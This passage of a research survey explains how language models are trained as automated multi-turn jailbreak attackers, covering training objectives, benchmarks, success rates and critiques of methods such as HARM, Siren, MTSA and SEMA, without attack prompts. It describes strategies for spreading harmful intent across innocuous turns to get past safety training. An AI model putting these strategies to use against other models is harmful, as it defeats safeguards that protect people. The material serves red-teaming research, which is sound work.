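# Multi-turn jailbreaking of language models: how attackers are trained and what the evidence shows

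## What a trained multi-turn attacker is

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Companies put chat models through safety training before release, and testers (red teams) then look for jailbreaks that still work. People can write multi-turn jailbreaks, which spread over a conversation, by hand, but this takes skill and time. Since about 2024, researchers have been training language models to do it instead. One model, the attacker, learns to draw harmful answers from another, the target, so that developers can find weak points before malicious users do. This report covers the objectives of this training and the evidence about its results, and contains no attack prompts or training settings.

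### Why several turns can succeed where one fails

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, starts from the observation that safety training works best on a request that is openly harmful and arrives all at once. An attacker can spread its objective over several messages that each look harmless alone. The early messages set up an innocent context and a cooperative exchange. By the time the request becomes specific, the target is continuing a text that includes its own earlier answers, and it is less likely to refuse.

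*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, compares whole conversations with single messages from ADV-LLM, a model that specialises in one-message attacks, on the same set of harmful requests. The conversations exposed more weaknesses, although they included messages that would have passed as benign on their own.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied why these jailbreaks work by examining the internal activations of two models. These were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and the same model with circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model so that its internal representations of harmful text diverge from the original ones and the harmful output breaks off. The team trained small classifiers (probes) on the activations to tell harmful from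 harmless single-turn exchanges, and the probes classified more than 99% of unseen examples correctly. They then applied the probes to the final, harmful reply in five successful multi-turn jailbreaks, starting with only the last turn in context and gradually adding earlier turns. As the history grew, the probes classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, even though its wording was unchanged. The steepest fall usually came with the first added turn.

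One possible explanation, offered by Bullwinkel and colleagues, is that no single message carries explicit harmful context, so the model's activations stay in the region where it normally complies. The evidence is thin, since it comes from five conversations and one model family. The probes were also trained only on single-turn text and might misread activations that a long history has shifted. The defended model's behaviour does support the explanation, however. Its developers had reported that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%, but 54.2% of the automated multi-turn attacks in the new study succeeded, according to an automatic scorer that the team did not always agree with. When the team put the whole history into one user message, the probe readings hardly changed, so apparently the accumulated context matters rather than its division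 into messages. The attacker uses the conversation to get the target to help write that context.

The reported gains from extra turns can be large. *AutoAdv* (2025) describes an attacker that rewrites its messages based on the replies, and reports a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one. Some of that gap may come from having five chances instead of one.

### Attacker, target and judge

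A multi-turn attack involves three models. The attacker writes the adversarial messages, and the target, which many papers call the victim, answers them. The judge scores whether the target's reply fulfils the original harmful request. A turn is one attacker message and the reply to it, and a trajectory is a complete conversation.

*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge's verdict as $s = \mathcal{J}(q, r_T)$, where $q$ is the harmful request and $r_T$ is the target's reply in the last turn. The formula does not include the earlier replies, so they can be entirely harmless, and most of them are in a well-built attack.

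The attacker learns from a judge's scores during training, and a judge's verdicts during testing are the published result. If the same judge is used for both, the attacker may learn that judge's quirks instead of learning to defeat the target, and the test will not reveal it. For this reason, Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, used one classifier to train their attacker and a different one to test it.

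The attacker has no more access to the target than an ordinary user. In this black-box setting, as Zhang and colleagues define it, the attacker only sends and receives text. It cannot see the target's parameters, hidden states, output probabilities, safety classifiers or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). White-box attacks use such internals. The best-known family uses the target's gradients or output probabilities to compute a string of characters that makes compliance more likely. Feng and colleagues note that these searches require a lot of computation and transfer poorly to other models.

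Black-box access also shapes the training. Researchers update the attacker's weights but treat the target as a black box, even when it is an open-weight model running on their own machines. They don't use gradients through the target's replies to work out which words the attacker should change, so the attacker has to learn from examples, comparisons, or trial and error.

### The conversation as a decision problem

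Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (*There are Levels to It*, 2025) and Park and colleagues both describe the attack as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation that follows. Here $x_0$ is the harmful request, $x_t$ is the attacker's message in turn $t$, and $y_t$ is the target's reply. The process has the following parts.

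- The state is the request plus the history so far: $s_1 = (x_0)$, and for later turns $s_t = (x_0, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1})$.
- The action is the next message, which the attacker draws from its own distribution over texts, $x_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)$. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the attacker (the "policy") and $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- The transition is the target's reply. It joins the history and produces the next state.
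- The reward is the judge's score, $r_t = \mathcal{J}(x_0, y_t)$.

Training looks for the weights that maximise the expected total reward over a conversation of $T$ turns,

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Many methods score only the last reply, and the sum then shrinks to a single term.

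The attacker cannot control the transition. The target samples its reply token by token, so the same message can get a useful answer one time and a refusal the next, and the attacker has no formula for the probabilities. Attackers differ in how much of the state they use. A closed-loop attacker reads the replies before it writes each new message, while an open-loop attacker writes all its messages from $x_0$ alone.

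According to Belaire and colleagues, the problem is hard for ordinary reinforcement learning because the number of possible conversations is unlimited, an attack can take many turns, and the reward is sparse, often coming only at the end. Suppose a five-turn conversation ends in a refusal and scores 0. The second message may have made the target more likely to refuse, or the fifth may have been clumsy after four good ones, but the score is the same either way. Working out which turns caused the result is called credit assignment, and most disagreements about how to train an attacker stem from this problem.

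### Three training objectives

Three general methods of training language models recur in this literature. None of them has anything specifically to do with jailbreaks.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs. For an input $q$ and an example output $o$ with $|o|$ tokens (word fragments), it maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{\ell=1}^{|o|} \log \pi_\theta(o_\ell \mid q, o_{<\ell})\right].$$

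Each step makes every token of the example slightly more probable, given the tokens before it. The formula weights all examples equally and does not include whether a message worked, so the quality of the attacker depends on who chose the examples and how.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs. For an input $x$ there are two outputs, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. For an attacker, $x$ might be the conversation so far and the two outputs might be candidate next messages, of which one drew the more harmful reply. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from a common model of preferences in which the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the two outputs. Ordinarily one would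 first train a separate model to estimate those rewards. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can skip this step. If a model maximises reward while staying close to a reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of its former self, the reward of an output $y$ must equal $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on $x$ alone. In the difference $r_w - r_l$ that extra term cancels, which leaves a loss that contains only the model and its reference copy:

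$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(h_w - h_l)\big].$$

Here $h_w$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred output's probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference copy. The term $h_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected output.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. With $\beta = 1$ for easy arithmetic, the loss starts at $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$, because the model and the reference are identical and both logarithms are 0. Once the preferred message is twice as probable as it was at the start and the rejected one is half as probable, the bracket equals $\log 4$, $\sigma$ gives 0.8 and the loss drops to about 0.22. The weight of this pair in the update also falls, from 0.5 to 0.2, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

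Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that Shao and colleagues introduced for mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods trained a second large network to predict how well an output would do, and measured the actual result against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network. The model produces a group of $G$ outputs for the same input, a scorer gives each one a reward $r_i$, and the average of the group serves as the yardstick. The advantage of output $i$ is

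$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\text{sd}(r)$ is their standard deviation. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{avg}_{i}\,\operatorname{avg}_{\ell}\ m_{i,\ell}\big] - \beta D, \qquad m_{i,\ell} = \min\big(\rho_{i,\ell}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,\ell}\hat{A}_i\big).$$

The objective averages $m_{i,\ell}$ over the tokens $\ell$ of each output and then over the outputs $i$ of the group.

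The ratio $\rho_{i,\ell}$ is the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Training raises this ratio when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The clipped ratio $\bar{\rho}_{i,\ell}$ limits the ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which removes any gain from moving beyond that narrow range. $D$ measures how far the model has moved from the reference copy, and the term $\beta D$ penalises that movement.

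SFT and DPO usually learn from a fixed set of texts, while GRPO learns from outputs the model generates during training, so its data change as the model improves. In the mathematical experiments in *DeepSeekMath*, a method that drew fresh samples from the current model performed about as well as its fixed-data counterpart early in training and clearly better later.

### What four conversations teach, and what four refusals do not

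Suppose an attacker holds four conversations with the target about the same harmful request, and the judge scores the final replies 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.415.

| Conversation | Final score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |
| B | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |
| C | 0.5 | +0.125 | +0.30 |
| D | 1 | +0.625 | +1.51 |

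The update makes the messages in A and B less likely, those in C slightly more likely, and those in D much more likely. In the simplest version, every message in D receives the same +1.51, including any that contributed nothing.

A conversation's advantage depends on how the other conversations scored. Conversation C scored 0.5 and had an advantage of +0.30. If the other three conversations had all scored 1, the mean would have been 0.875, and C's advantage would have been −1.73 for the same score.

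Now let the target refuse all four times. The scores are 0, 0, 0 and 0, and so is the mean. No conversation is better or worse than its group, and every advantage is 0, provided that a small constant in the denominator keeps the formula from dividing zero by zero. The reward teaches the attacker nothing. The only active part of the objective is the penalty for drift, which pulls the attacker back towards its reference copy. (Four scores of 1 have the same effect, but an attacker in that position has little left to learn.)

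This is why a target that always refuses is hard to learn against. If the judge scores each conversation only 0 or 1 and the attacker succeeds in 1% of conversations, a group of four contains no success with probability $0.99^4$, or about 96%. At a success rate of 25%, that probability is 32%. Graded scores reduce the problem, since one half-useful answer can give a conversation a higher score than the rest of its group.

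A resistant target makes it harder for an attacker to learn but doesn't rule it out. Park and colleagues trained an attacker against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then tried it on GPT-OSS-20B, a more resistant open-weight model from OpenAI. It succeeded on 1.2% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, when it had one attempt and only the last reply counted. Attackers trained directly against GPT-OSS-20B averaged between 88% and 96% on that model, though on a more generous measure that allowed three attempts and counted a success at any of five turns.

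### Attack success rate and the usual test sets

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful. Because attackers and targets both sample their words at random, a second attempt at the same request can turn out differently, so papers also report ASR@k, the share of requests on which at least one of $k$ separate attempts succeeds. For a test set of $N$ requests, let $b_n$ equal 1 if at least one of the $k$ attempts on request $n$ succeeds, and 0 if they all fail. Then

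$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_N}{N}.$$

The choice of $k$ can greatly change the measured success rate. If every attempt on every request succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others, then ASR@1 is 30%, ASR@3 is 66% and ASR@10 is 97%. If instead the attacker always succeeds on 30% of the requests and never on the rest, all three figures are 30%. Real attackers fall between these two cases. Training may also change the figures by different amounts. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning on math problems made the model's most frequent answer right more often, but didn't change the chance that at least one of many answers was right. An attacker whose training had the same effect would improve much more on ASR@1 than on ASR@k.

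Papers also differ in whether they count a harmful reply at any turn or only at the end, and they use different judges, so two published success rates may not measure the same thing.

Four collections of harmful requests supply most of the tests.

| Test set | Size | How attacker studies use it |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 requests | Often for training, sometimes for testing as well |
| HarmBench | 320 text requests in its test portion | A "standard" subset: 159 requests for Zhang and colleagues, 200 for Park and colleagues |
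| StrongREJECT | 313 requests | 288 after Park and colleagues removed overlaps with AdvBench |
| JailbreakBench | 100 requests | 55 after they removed overlaps with AdvBench and HarmBench |

The overlaps can distort results, because an attacker may do well on requests it trained on and badly on new ones. Park and colleagues trained on AdvBench and tested only on the other three sets. In *SEMA-Auto*, a successor to SEMA, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained on 80% of AdvBench's 520 requests, then reported results on all 520, including those used in training. Their HarmBench results are a better guide to how the attacker handles new requests.

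### The prompted attackers that came first

The first automated multi-turn attackers involved no training. Researchers gave a capable general-purpose model written instructions for a strategy. Crescendo, by Russinovich and colleagues, opens with innocuous questions and escalates gradually, building on the target's earlier answers. ActorAttack, by Ren and colleagues, plans a conversation around "actors" connected to the harmful request and revises the plan if needed, based on the target's replies. X-Teaming, by Rahman and colleagues, uses several agents to plan the attack, carry it out and check the result, and it rewrites weak messages using the judge's scores. Zhang and colleagues split these three methods and two others into components and recombined them under equal conditions. They found that how a method writes its messages accounted for most of the variation in success, while its rules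 for revising and retrying brought moderate gains.

These methods are the baselines that a trained attacker has to beat. They rely on the general ability of a large model, often a commercial one, for every attack, whereas a trained attacker can be small and need little compute to run. Park and colleagues list average success rates of 30% for Crescendo, 66% for ActorAttack and 73% for X-Teaming, compared with 86% for TROJail and 87% for SEMA, two earlier trained attackers. The averages cover four open-weight targets and three test sets, with three attempts of up to five turns each. The trained attackers' lead is provisional, because Park and colleagues took most of the figures from the TROJail study without rerunning the methods, and Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks changes substantially with the search budget and the judge.

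### Four views on how an attacker should learn

Researchers who train attackers disagree mostly about what the learning signal should apply to. Siren and MTSA apply it to individual turns. Their attackers first imitate good examples, then learn through DPO to favour the better of two messages. SEMA (Feng and colleagues) has the attacker write the whole plan before the conversation begins and rewards the plan according to the target's last reply. *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a closed-loop attacker on the outcome of the whole conversation, with some additional scores for individual turns, on the grounds that turn-by-turn preferences undervalue early messages that look harmless but prepare for later ones. *Not All Turns Matter* (Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that each turn should receive its own credit, because a single score for the whole conversation rewards wasted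 turns along with decisive ones.

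## Fine-tuning and preference methods that learn turn by turn

In 2024 and early 2025, researchers typically trained multi-turn attackers on collected conversations in which a person or another model attacked a language model. They picked out messages that had worked and trained the attacker, one message at a time, to write similar ones. HARM, Siren and MTSA all work this way, but they use different rules to decide whether a message has worked. Those rules matter for the main criticism of the approach, which is that it makes attackers short-sighted.

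### The case for stored conversations

An attacker that learns only from its own attempts learns nothing while every attempt fails, as in the example of the four refusals. Training on stored conversations avoids this problem because the successes can come from other sources, such as human testers, a larger model or an easier target. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, researchers can train on that one and discard the rest.

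Training on stored conversations also takes less compute than online reinforcement learning, which needs the attacker and the target to write new conversations turn by turn throughout training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), who introduced HARM in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, decided against PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, because multi-turn conversations would have made it too slow. With a stored set, researchers generate the conversations once and can read and filter them before training. They then use ordinary SFT or DPO, and the fixed set of examples makes training more stable.

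Work on other tasks suggests that this is more than a stopgap. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a method that samples conversations from a fixed model, weights each by its reward, and runs SFT on the weighted set. The method reportedly matches or beats multi-turn reinforcement learning while using about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. The study is not about jailbreaks, so the result may not hold for targets that refuse most of the time.

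Training on stored conversations has a drawback that *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) calls covariate shift. The model is trained to continue conversations that someone else began, but in use it has to continue conversations that it began itself. An attacker that has only seen a skilled tester's opening may respond poorly after a clumsy opening of its own, even if it imitates the stored messages well. Collecting fresh conversations from the current attacker reduces the problem but gives up part of the saving from reusing stored ones.

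### Imitating people, then keeping the message with the worst reply

HARM has two parts. One generates about 128,000 opening questions from a detailed taxonomy of risks, so that the tests also cover unusual cases. The other is an attacker that continues the conversation after the opening question.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used 38,961 dialogues published by Anthropic to train this attacker. In them, human testers tried to provoke language models into harmful answers. The team reversed the usual fine-tuning roles by training the model only on the testers' messages instead of the assistant's replies.

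Imitation doesn't tell the attacker which messages work on a particular target, so the team also trained a safety reward model, which gives each reply a score. It learned from pairs of replies to the same input $x$, one safer ($y_s$) and one less safe ($y_u$), by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_s) - R(x, y_u)\big).$$

DPO is based on the same model of preferences. The reward model was correct on 72.5% of the comparisons in a public test set of multi-turn preferences, close to the 74.7% scored by a safety model that Meta had trained on far more data.

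The attacker then improved through rejection sampling. At each turn it wrote several candidate messages, the target answered all of them, and the reward model scored the replies. The team kept the message whose reply had the lowest safety score,

$$x_t^{*} = \arg\min_{k}\ R\big(y_t^{(k)}\big),$$

where $y_t^{(k)}$ is the reply to candidate $k$, and fine-tuned the attacker on the messages it had kept. The formula contains only the reply in turn $t$. A message that draws a harmless answer now but makes a harmful one possible two turns later loses to any message with a slightly worse reply today.

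Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured the flipping rate, the share of conversations in which the safety score drops by at least a set amount from one turn to the next. Rejection sampling raised it on all three targets they tested, and most on those that had resisted best before. They also compared both versions of the attacker with GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted to do the same job, on 100 questions against Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-3.5-Turbo did better than the attacker that had only imitated people and worse than the one that had gone through rejection sampling. GPT-3.5-Turbo often changed the subject when the target refused.

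Like the training rule, the flipping rate depends only on how far the safety score drops in a single step. If the score falls from 8 to 5, then to 2 and then to −1, the total drop is 9, but the conversation doesn't count as a success at a threshold of 6 because each step is a drop of only 3. HARM's results therefore provide little evidence of how well it can lead a target gradually towards a harmful answer.

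### Keeping whole conversations that worked

In *Siren*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) chose their training examples differently. A language model split each harmful request into a short series of questions, and GPT-4o, standing in for the target, answered them in order. Another model labelled each reply as harmful or harmless. Whenever a reply was harmful, Zhao and Zhang kept the conversation up to that point and trained the attacker on all the questions in it, including those that had drawn harmless replies.

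Zhao and Zhang call this turn-level feedback because the labels apply to single turns, but Siren chooses examples based on the conversation's outcome. As a result, it treats every message in a successful conversation as good, whether or not the message contributed to the success.

After SFT on these examples, the attacker was trained with DPO. In each pair, the preferred message came from the kept conversations, and the rejected one came from a weaker model whose output was often ineffective or in the wrong language or format. Such pairs teach the attacker to avoid obviously bad messages. They probably teach it much less about choosing between two competent ones, because the ranking doesn't depend on how a target responded to the two messages in the pair.

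Zhao and Zhang tested nine combinations of attacker and training data. The highest success rates were 90% against Gemini-1.5-Pro, with Llama-3-8B as the attacker, and 70% against GPT-4o, with Mistral-7B as the attacker. The averages over all nine were about 70% and 54%, respectively. Both targets date from 2024, so these figures are out of date. Every figure for a commercial target is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with a sample of 50 requests. If so, the 70% against GPT-4o has a margin of error of about 13 points.

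The measured success rate also depends on the judge. GPT-4 judged the published results. When Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the same outputs from GPT-4o, the success rate was 4% instead of 70%. Zhao and Zhang checked a subset by hand and found that Llama Guard missed many harmful replies, while GPT-4o's verdicts were close to the human ones. Other researchers have since measured much lower success rates for Siren.

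Zhao and Zhang ran an ablation study, removing parts of the training, which helps show where the performance came from. They trained attackers on each of two styles of splitting up requests, and on both together. The table gives the average success rate over four targets, with 50 requests and Mistral-7B as the attacker.

| Training examples | No training | SFT only | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
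| Style A | 25.5% | 42.5% | 40.5% | 39.0% |
| Style B | 25.5% | 59.5% | 32.0% | 64.5% |
| Both styles | 25.5% | 51.0% | 32.5% | 67.5% |

SFT brought most of the improvement. Adding DPO after SFT improved results by 16.5 points with both styles and by 5 points with style B, but worsened them by 3.5 points with style A. With the full procedure, switching the examples from style A to style B changed the results by more than 25 points. The choice of conversations to imitate seems to have mattered more than the preference step, although with samples of 50, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

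Siren also supports the cost argument for training small attackers. Against Llama-3-8B, an attacker with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded on 26.5% of requests and one with 7 billion on 30.0%. Averaged over six targets, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral attacker succeeded about as often as ActorAttack (64% versus 63%), which used GPT-4o to write its messages, and it needed fewer turns. Siren had used GPT-4o earlier, to help produce the training data.

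### Judging a message by how the conversation ends

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) alternated between training an attacker and training a target. They first trained the attacker by supervised fine-tuning on example conversations in which the attacker wrote a short line of reasoning before each message. In each of the three rounds that followed, the two models held new conversations, which the team used to update both models. The target became harder to attack as a result.

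Guo and colleagues wanted to score each turn by its consequences, so they adapted a procedure that Gao and colleagues had developed for helpful assistants. They call the resulting score a future reward.

1. Stop a conversation at some turn and keep everything before that point.
2. Sample two alternative messages for the next turn.
3. Play both versions of the conversation to the end.
4. Score the two endings and compare them.

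The two versions are identical up to the split, so a difference between their endings comes from the two alternatives or from chance in later turns. Creating such pairs is easy with language models, because anyone can return to an earlier point by resubmitting the conversation up to there.

An invented example shows what the procedure adds. Two candidate messages in turn 2 of a five-turn conversation have these scores for harmfulness:

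| | Immediate reply | End of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Message B | 0.3 | 0.2 |

HARM's rule would keep message B. A comparison of the endings favours message A by 0.7.

A single continuation is a noisy measure of a message's quality. Suppose message A leads to success in 60% of all possible continuations and message B in 40%, and each continuation scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. With one continuation each, A alone succeeds in 36% of comparisons, B alone succeeds in 16%, and the rest are ties. About 31% of the comparisons that aren't ties therefore favor the worse message. The average difference in score over many comparisons is still $0.36 - 0.16 = 0.20$, which is the true difference, and this is what Gao and colleagues mean when they call the estimate unbiased.

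The next step is to turn the comparison into an update. Let $s$ be the shared conversation, $a$ and $a'$ the two alternatives, and $R$ and $R'$ the scores of their endings. Gao and colleagues minimise

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a' \mid s)}\right] - \big[R - R'\big]\right)^{2}.$$

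The derivation follows that of DPO, but with the expected future reward in place of the reward of a single output. It starts from

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} + c(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected score at the end of the conversation if the model chooses $a$ now and then continues as before. The coefficient $\eta$ controls how far the model may move. The term $c(s)$ cancels in the comparison of the two alternatives, as in DPO. Nobody knows the exact $Q$ values, so the two measured endings take their place. What remains is a regression problem: fit the change in the model's preferences to the difference in end scores. Like GRPO, the method needs no second network to predict results.

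With $\eta = 1$ and a difference of 0.7, the loss is smallest when the odds of choosing $a$ over $a'$ have grown by a factor of $e^{0.7}$, or about 2. With a difference of 0.05, it is smallest when the odds have grown by only about 5%.

The outer square has to cover the whole expression, as it does in the version of MTSA that Guo and colleagues published at the ACL conference and in the matching formula in Gao and colleagues. One text version of the preprint squares only the reward term, probably because of a conversion error. That formula could not work, since the reward term does not depend on the new model. The loss would keep falling as $a$ became less probable relative to $a'$, whichever of them led to the better ending.

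MTSA, however, uses this regression to train only the target. The actions $a$ and $a'$ are alternative replies, and the end score combines safety with helpfulness. MTSA trains the attacker with DPO. It samples alternative attacker messages, plays out the conversations, and uses the messages with the highest and lowest end scores as the preferred and rejected examples. For the attacker, the end score combines harmfulness with a bonus for variety.

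DPO uses only which of the two endings scored higher, not by how much. A pair that ended at 0.9 and 0.2 has the same influence as one that ended at 0.55 and 0.50, even though chance could easily have reversed the order of the second pair. Guo and colleagues say only that DPO was meant to strengthen the attacker's strategy, which does not explain why regression would have worked less well.

They tested the attacker after each round on 200 requests from AdvBench against six targets, three commercial and three open-weight. The average success rate was 58.08% after the first round, 61.10% after the second and 63.92% after the third. The first round already included DPO, so these figures do not show how good the attacker was after SFT alone. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 53.42%. With 1,200 attacks per round, a 3-point rise between rounds could be chance, but the total rise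 of nearly 6 points probably is not. The average rose by about 8 points on the open-weight targets and by 3.5 on the commercial ones. The results are also dated, since the commercial targets were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

Playing conversations to the end uses more tokens. In a comparison of ways to train the target, Guo and colleagues counted 2,158 tokens for their method, MTSA, and 1,792 for one that trains only on the last turn. That is an increase of about 20%. Their stated figure of 17% is the difference divided by the larger number. Training used fewer tokens, but regenerating the conversations more than cancelled the saving. They also list the long sampling time as a limitation. MTSA thus loses some of the efficiency of using stored conversations, but gains fresh data in each round and a better measure of each message.

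### The charge of short-sightedness

Xiong and colleagues call the training used in HARM, Siren and MTSA myopic. They say these methods sample several messages at each turn, rank them by the harmfulness of the immediate reply, and train the attacker on the highest-ranked ones. Early messages that set up a later harmful reply would therefore score badly. Xiong and colleagues found that in successful conversations, harmfulness rose sharply only at the final turn, so the scores of earlier replies gave little indication of which messages had helped.

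The account is accurate for HARM, whose rule uses one reply and nothing after it, but not for Siren or MTSA. For Siren, Zhao and Zhang keep early messages that get harmless replies as long as the conversation later succeeds, and their DPO pairs do not rank messages by the target's replies. MTSA updates its attacker on individual messages, as HARM does, but the attacker learns from pairs ranked by how the conversation ended.

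A method can update one message at a time without being short-sighted, as long as the score for each message includes its later effects. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF* (2026) proves a related point for ordinary conversational assistants. It breaks a multi-turn problem into single-turn ones and rewards each message with a learned estimate of how the conversation will turn out. Solving these smaller problems with a standard algorithm such as GRPO then amounts to an approximate improvement on the whole problem.

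Xiong and colleagues also report that, across four open-weight targets, MTSA had an average success rate of 67.31%, while an attacker trained with GRPO on the final reply alone averaged 81.43%. They conclude that optimising whole conversations is fundamentally more effective. But both attackers learned from the ends of conversations, so a preference for immediately harmful replies cannot explain the 14-point gap. GRPO's constant supply of fresh conversations might explain it, as might differences in the base models or in the targets used for training. The comparison also omits HARM, the system that best fits the criticism. A cleaner test would start with one attacker and one set of conversations and change only the score that ranks the messages.

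A weaker form of the criticism applies to MTSA. Guo and colleagues used the end score to choose between versions of a turn, but they had selected turns to rewrite by picking those with less harmful results, so the immediate reply still influenced which turns were compared. The trained attacker was also most effective early in the conversation. Its average harmfulness score rose from 2.56 in the first turn to 3.49 in the third, then fell to 2.15 by the eighth. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a strategy that relies on effective attacks in the first few turns, and say that the attacker cannot plan well over longer conversations. They also acknowledge that the hand-written templates behind the original examples limit what the attacker can learn. Ranking messages by how the conversation ends helps the attacker choose among the continuations it already produces, but cannot reward a strategy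 that never appears among them.

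## Planning the whole conversation in advance

SEMA, which Feng and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, trains an attacker to write all its messages before the conversation begins. The attacker cannot change this plan later, whereas Siren, HARM and MTSA learn to continue a conversation. Feng and colleagues argue that an attacker that reads the replies has far more possibilities to search, and that the replies tend to make it drift from the original request.

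### The search-space argument

Suppose the attacker chooses among $m$ messages at every turn and the target has $n$ possible replies. After $T$ turns there are $(mn)^T$ possible conversations, but only $m^T$ possible sequences of attacker messages. With ten messages, ten replies and five turns, that is 10 billion conversations and 100,000 sequences. Each further turn multiplies the number of conversations by 100 and the number of sequences by 10. The real numbers are much larger, since both sides write free text.

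An open-loop attacker only has to find a good sequence. In the notation used earlier, it draws all its messages at once from the request alone:

$$(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_0).$$

A closed-loop attacker, which responds to the target's replies, needs a good next message for every conversation history it might encounter. According to Feng and colleagues, earlier multi-turn methods searched only a small part of this space, using hand-written scripts or templates for known strategies. SEMA instead plans all the attacker's messages in advance, without using the target's replies, and leaves the choice of strategy open.

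Because the attacker doesn't have to wait for the target, it can also write many plans in one batch. On one GPU, SEMA processed the 159 HarmBench requests in about 25 seconds. Crescendo took six minutes and X-Teaming more than two hours, although X-Teaming ran its attacks one after another and on different hardware. SEMA's time apparently covers only writing the plans, which still have to be sent to a target, while the other two times include the conversations with the target. The same training and testing also cover single-turn attacks, which are plans with $T = 1$.

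The argument is only that planning in advance makes a good attack easier to find. The best closed-loop attacker is still at least as good as the best open-loop one, because it could ignore the replies and follow a fixed plan. The saving in training is also smaller than the count suggests, since training still requires playing every plan against a target to score it, and the score depends on replies that vary from run to run.

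### How a conversation loses its purpose

The second reason is intent drift, in which the conversation moves away from the original harmful request. An attack that begins with a request for hacking instructions might end in a discussion of the ethics of hacking, and so fail even though the target never refused. A small detour can help by making the target less likely to refuse, so attackers aim to limit drift rather than eliminate it.

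Feng and colleagues argue that reading the replies makes drift worse. If the target answers an early message with a mild, safe deflection, the attacker's next message responds to that deflection, and the conversation may never return to the request. Xiong and colleagues, who train a closed-loop attacker, also describe failed conversations as drifting towards harmless content or an unrelated harm. SEMA-Auto does read the replies, but Feng and colleagues still had the untrained model write its first practice attacks as fixed plans, because the model drifted when it interacted with the target.

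### Two stages of training

Reinforcement learning needs samples it can score, and an ordinary chat model provides few. Models with strong safety training often refuse to write attacks, while weaker ones write text that a program cannot split into separate turns. Feng and colleagues therefore first fine-tune the attacker on its own plans. This stage is only meant to make the model reliably produce complete, well-formed plans, not to teach it any particular strategy. Unlike Zhao and Zhang with Siren, they don't select the plans that work. The method uses no outside collection of jailbreaks.

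The second stage uses GRPO. For each harmful request, the attacker writes a group of plans, and the training program sends each plan's messages one at a time to a training target. A scoring model then rates the target's last reply from 0 to 1, and a plan in the correct format gets one more point.

The attacker writes the plan as a single output, so GRPO can treat it like one answer to a math problem and give every message in it the same advantage. The attacker never sees the target's replies, but they affect training through the final score. A plan that works only if the target gives one particular reply will usually score worse than one whose messages make sense whatever the target says.

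### A reward that multiplies

The score for the last reply has three components, each between 0 and 1. Agreement $A$ measures how well the reply answers the original request, risk $K$ measures how harmful it is, and detail $D$ measures how concrete it is. Feng and colleagues combine them as

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,A\,(K + D).$$

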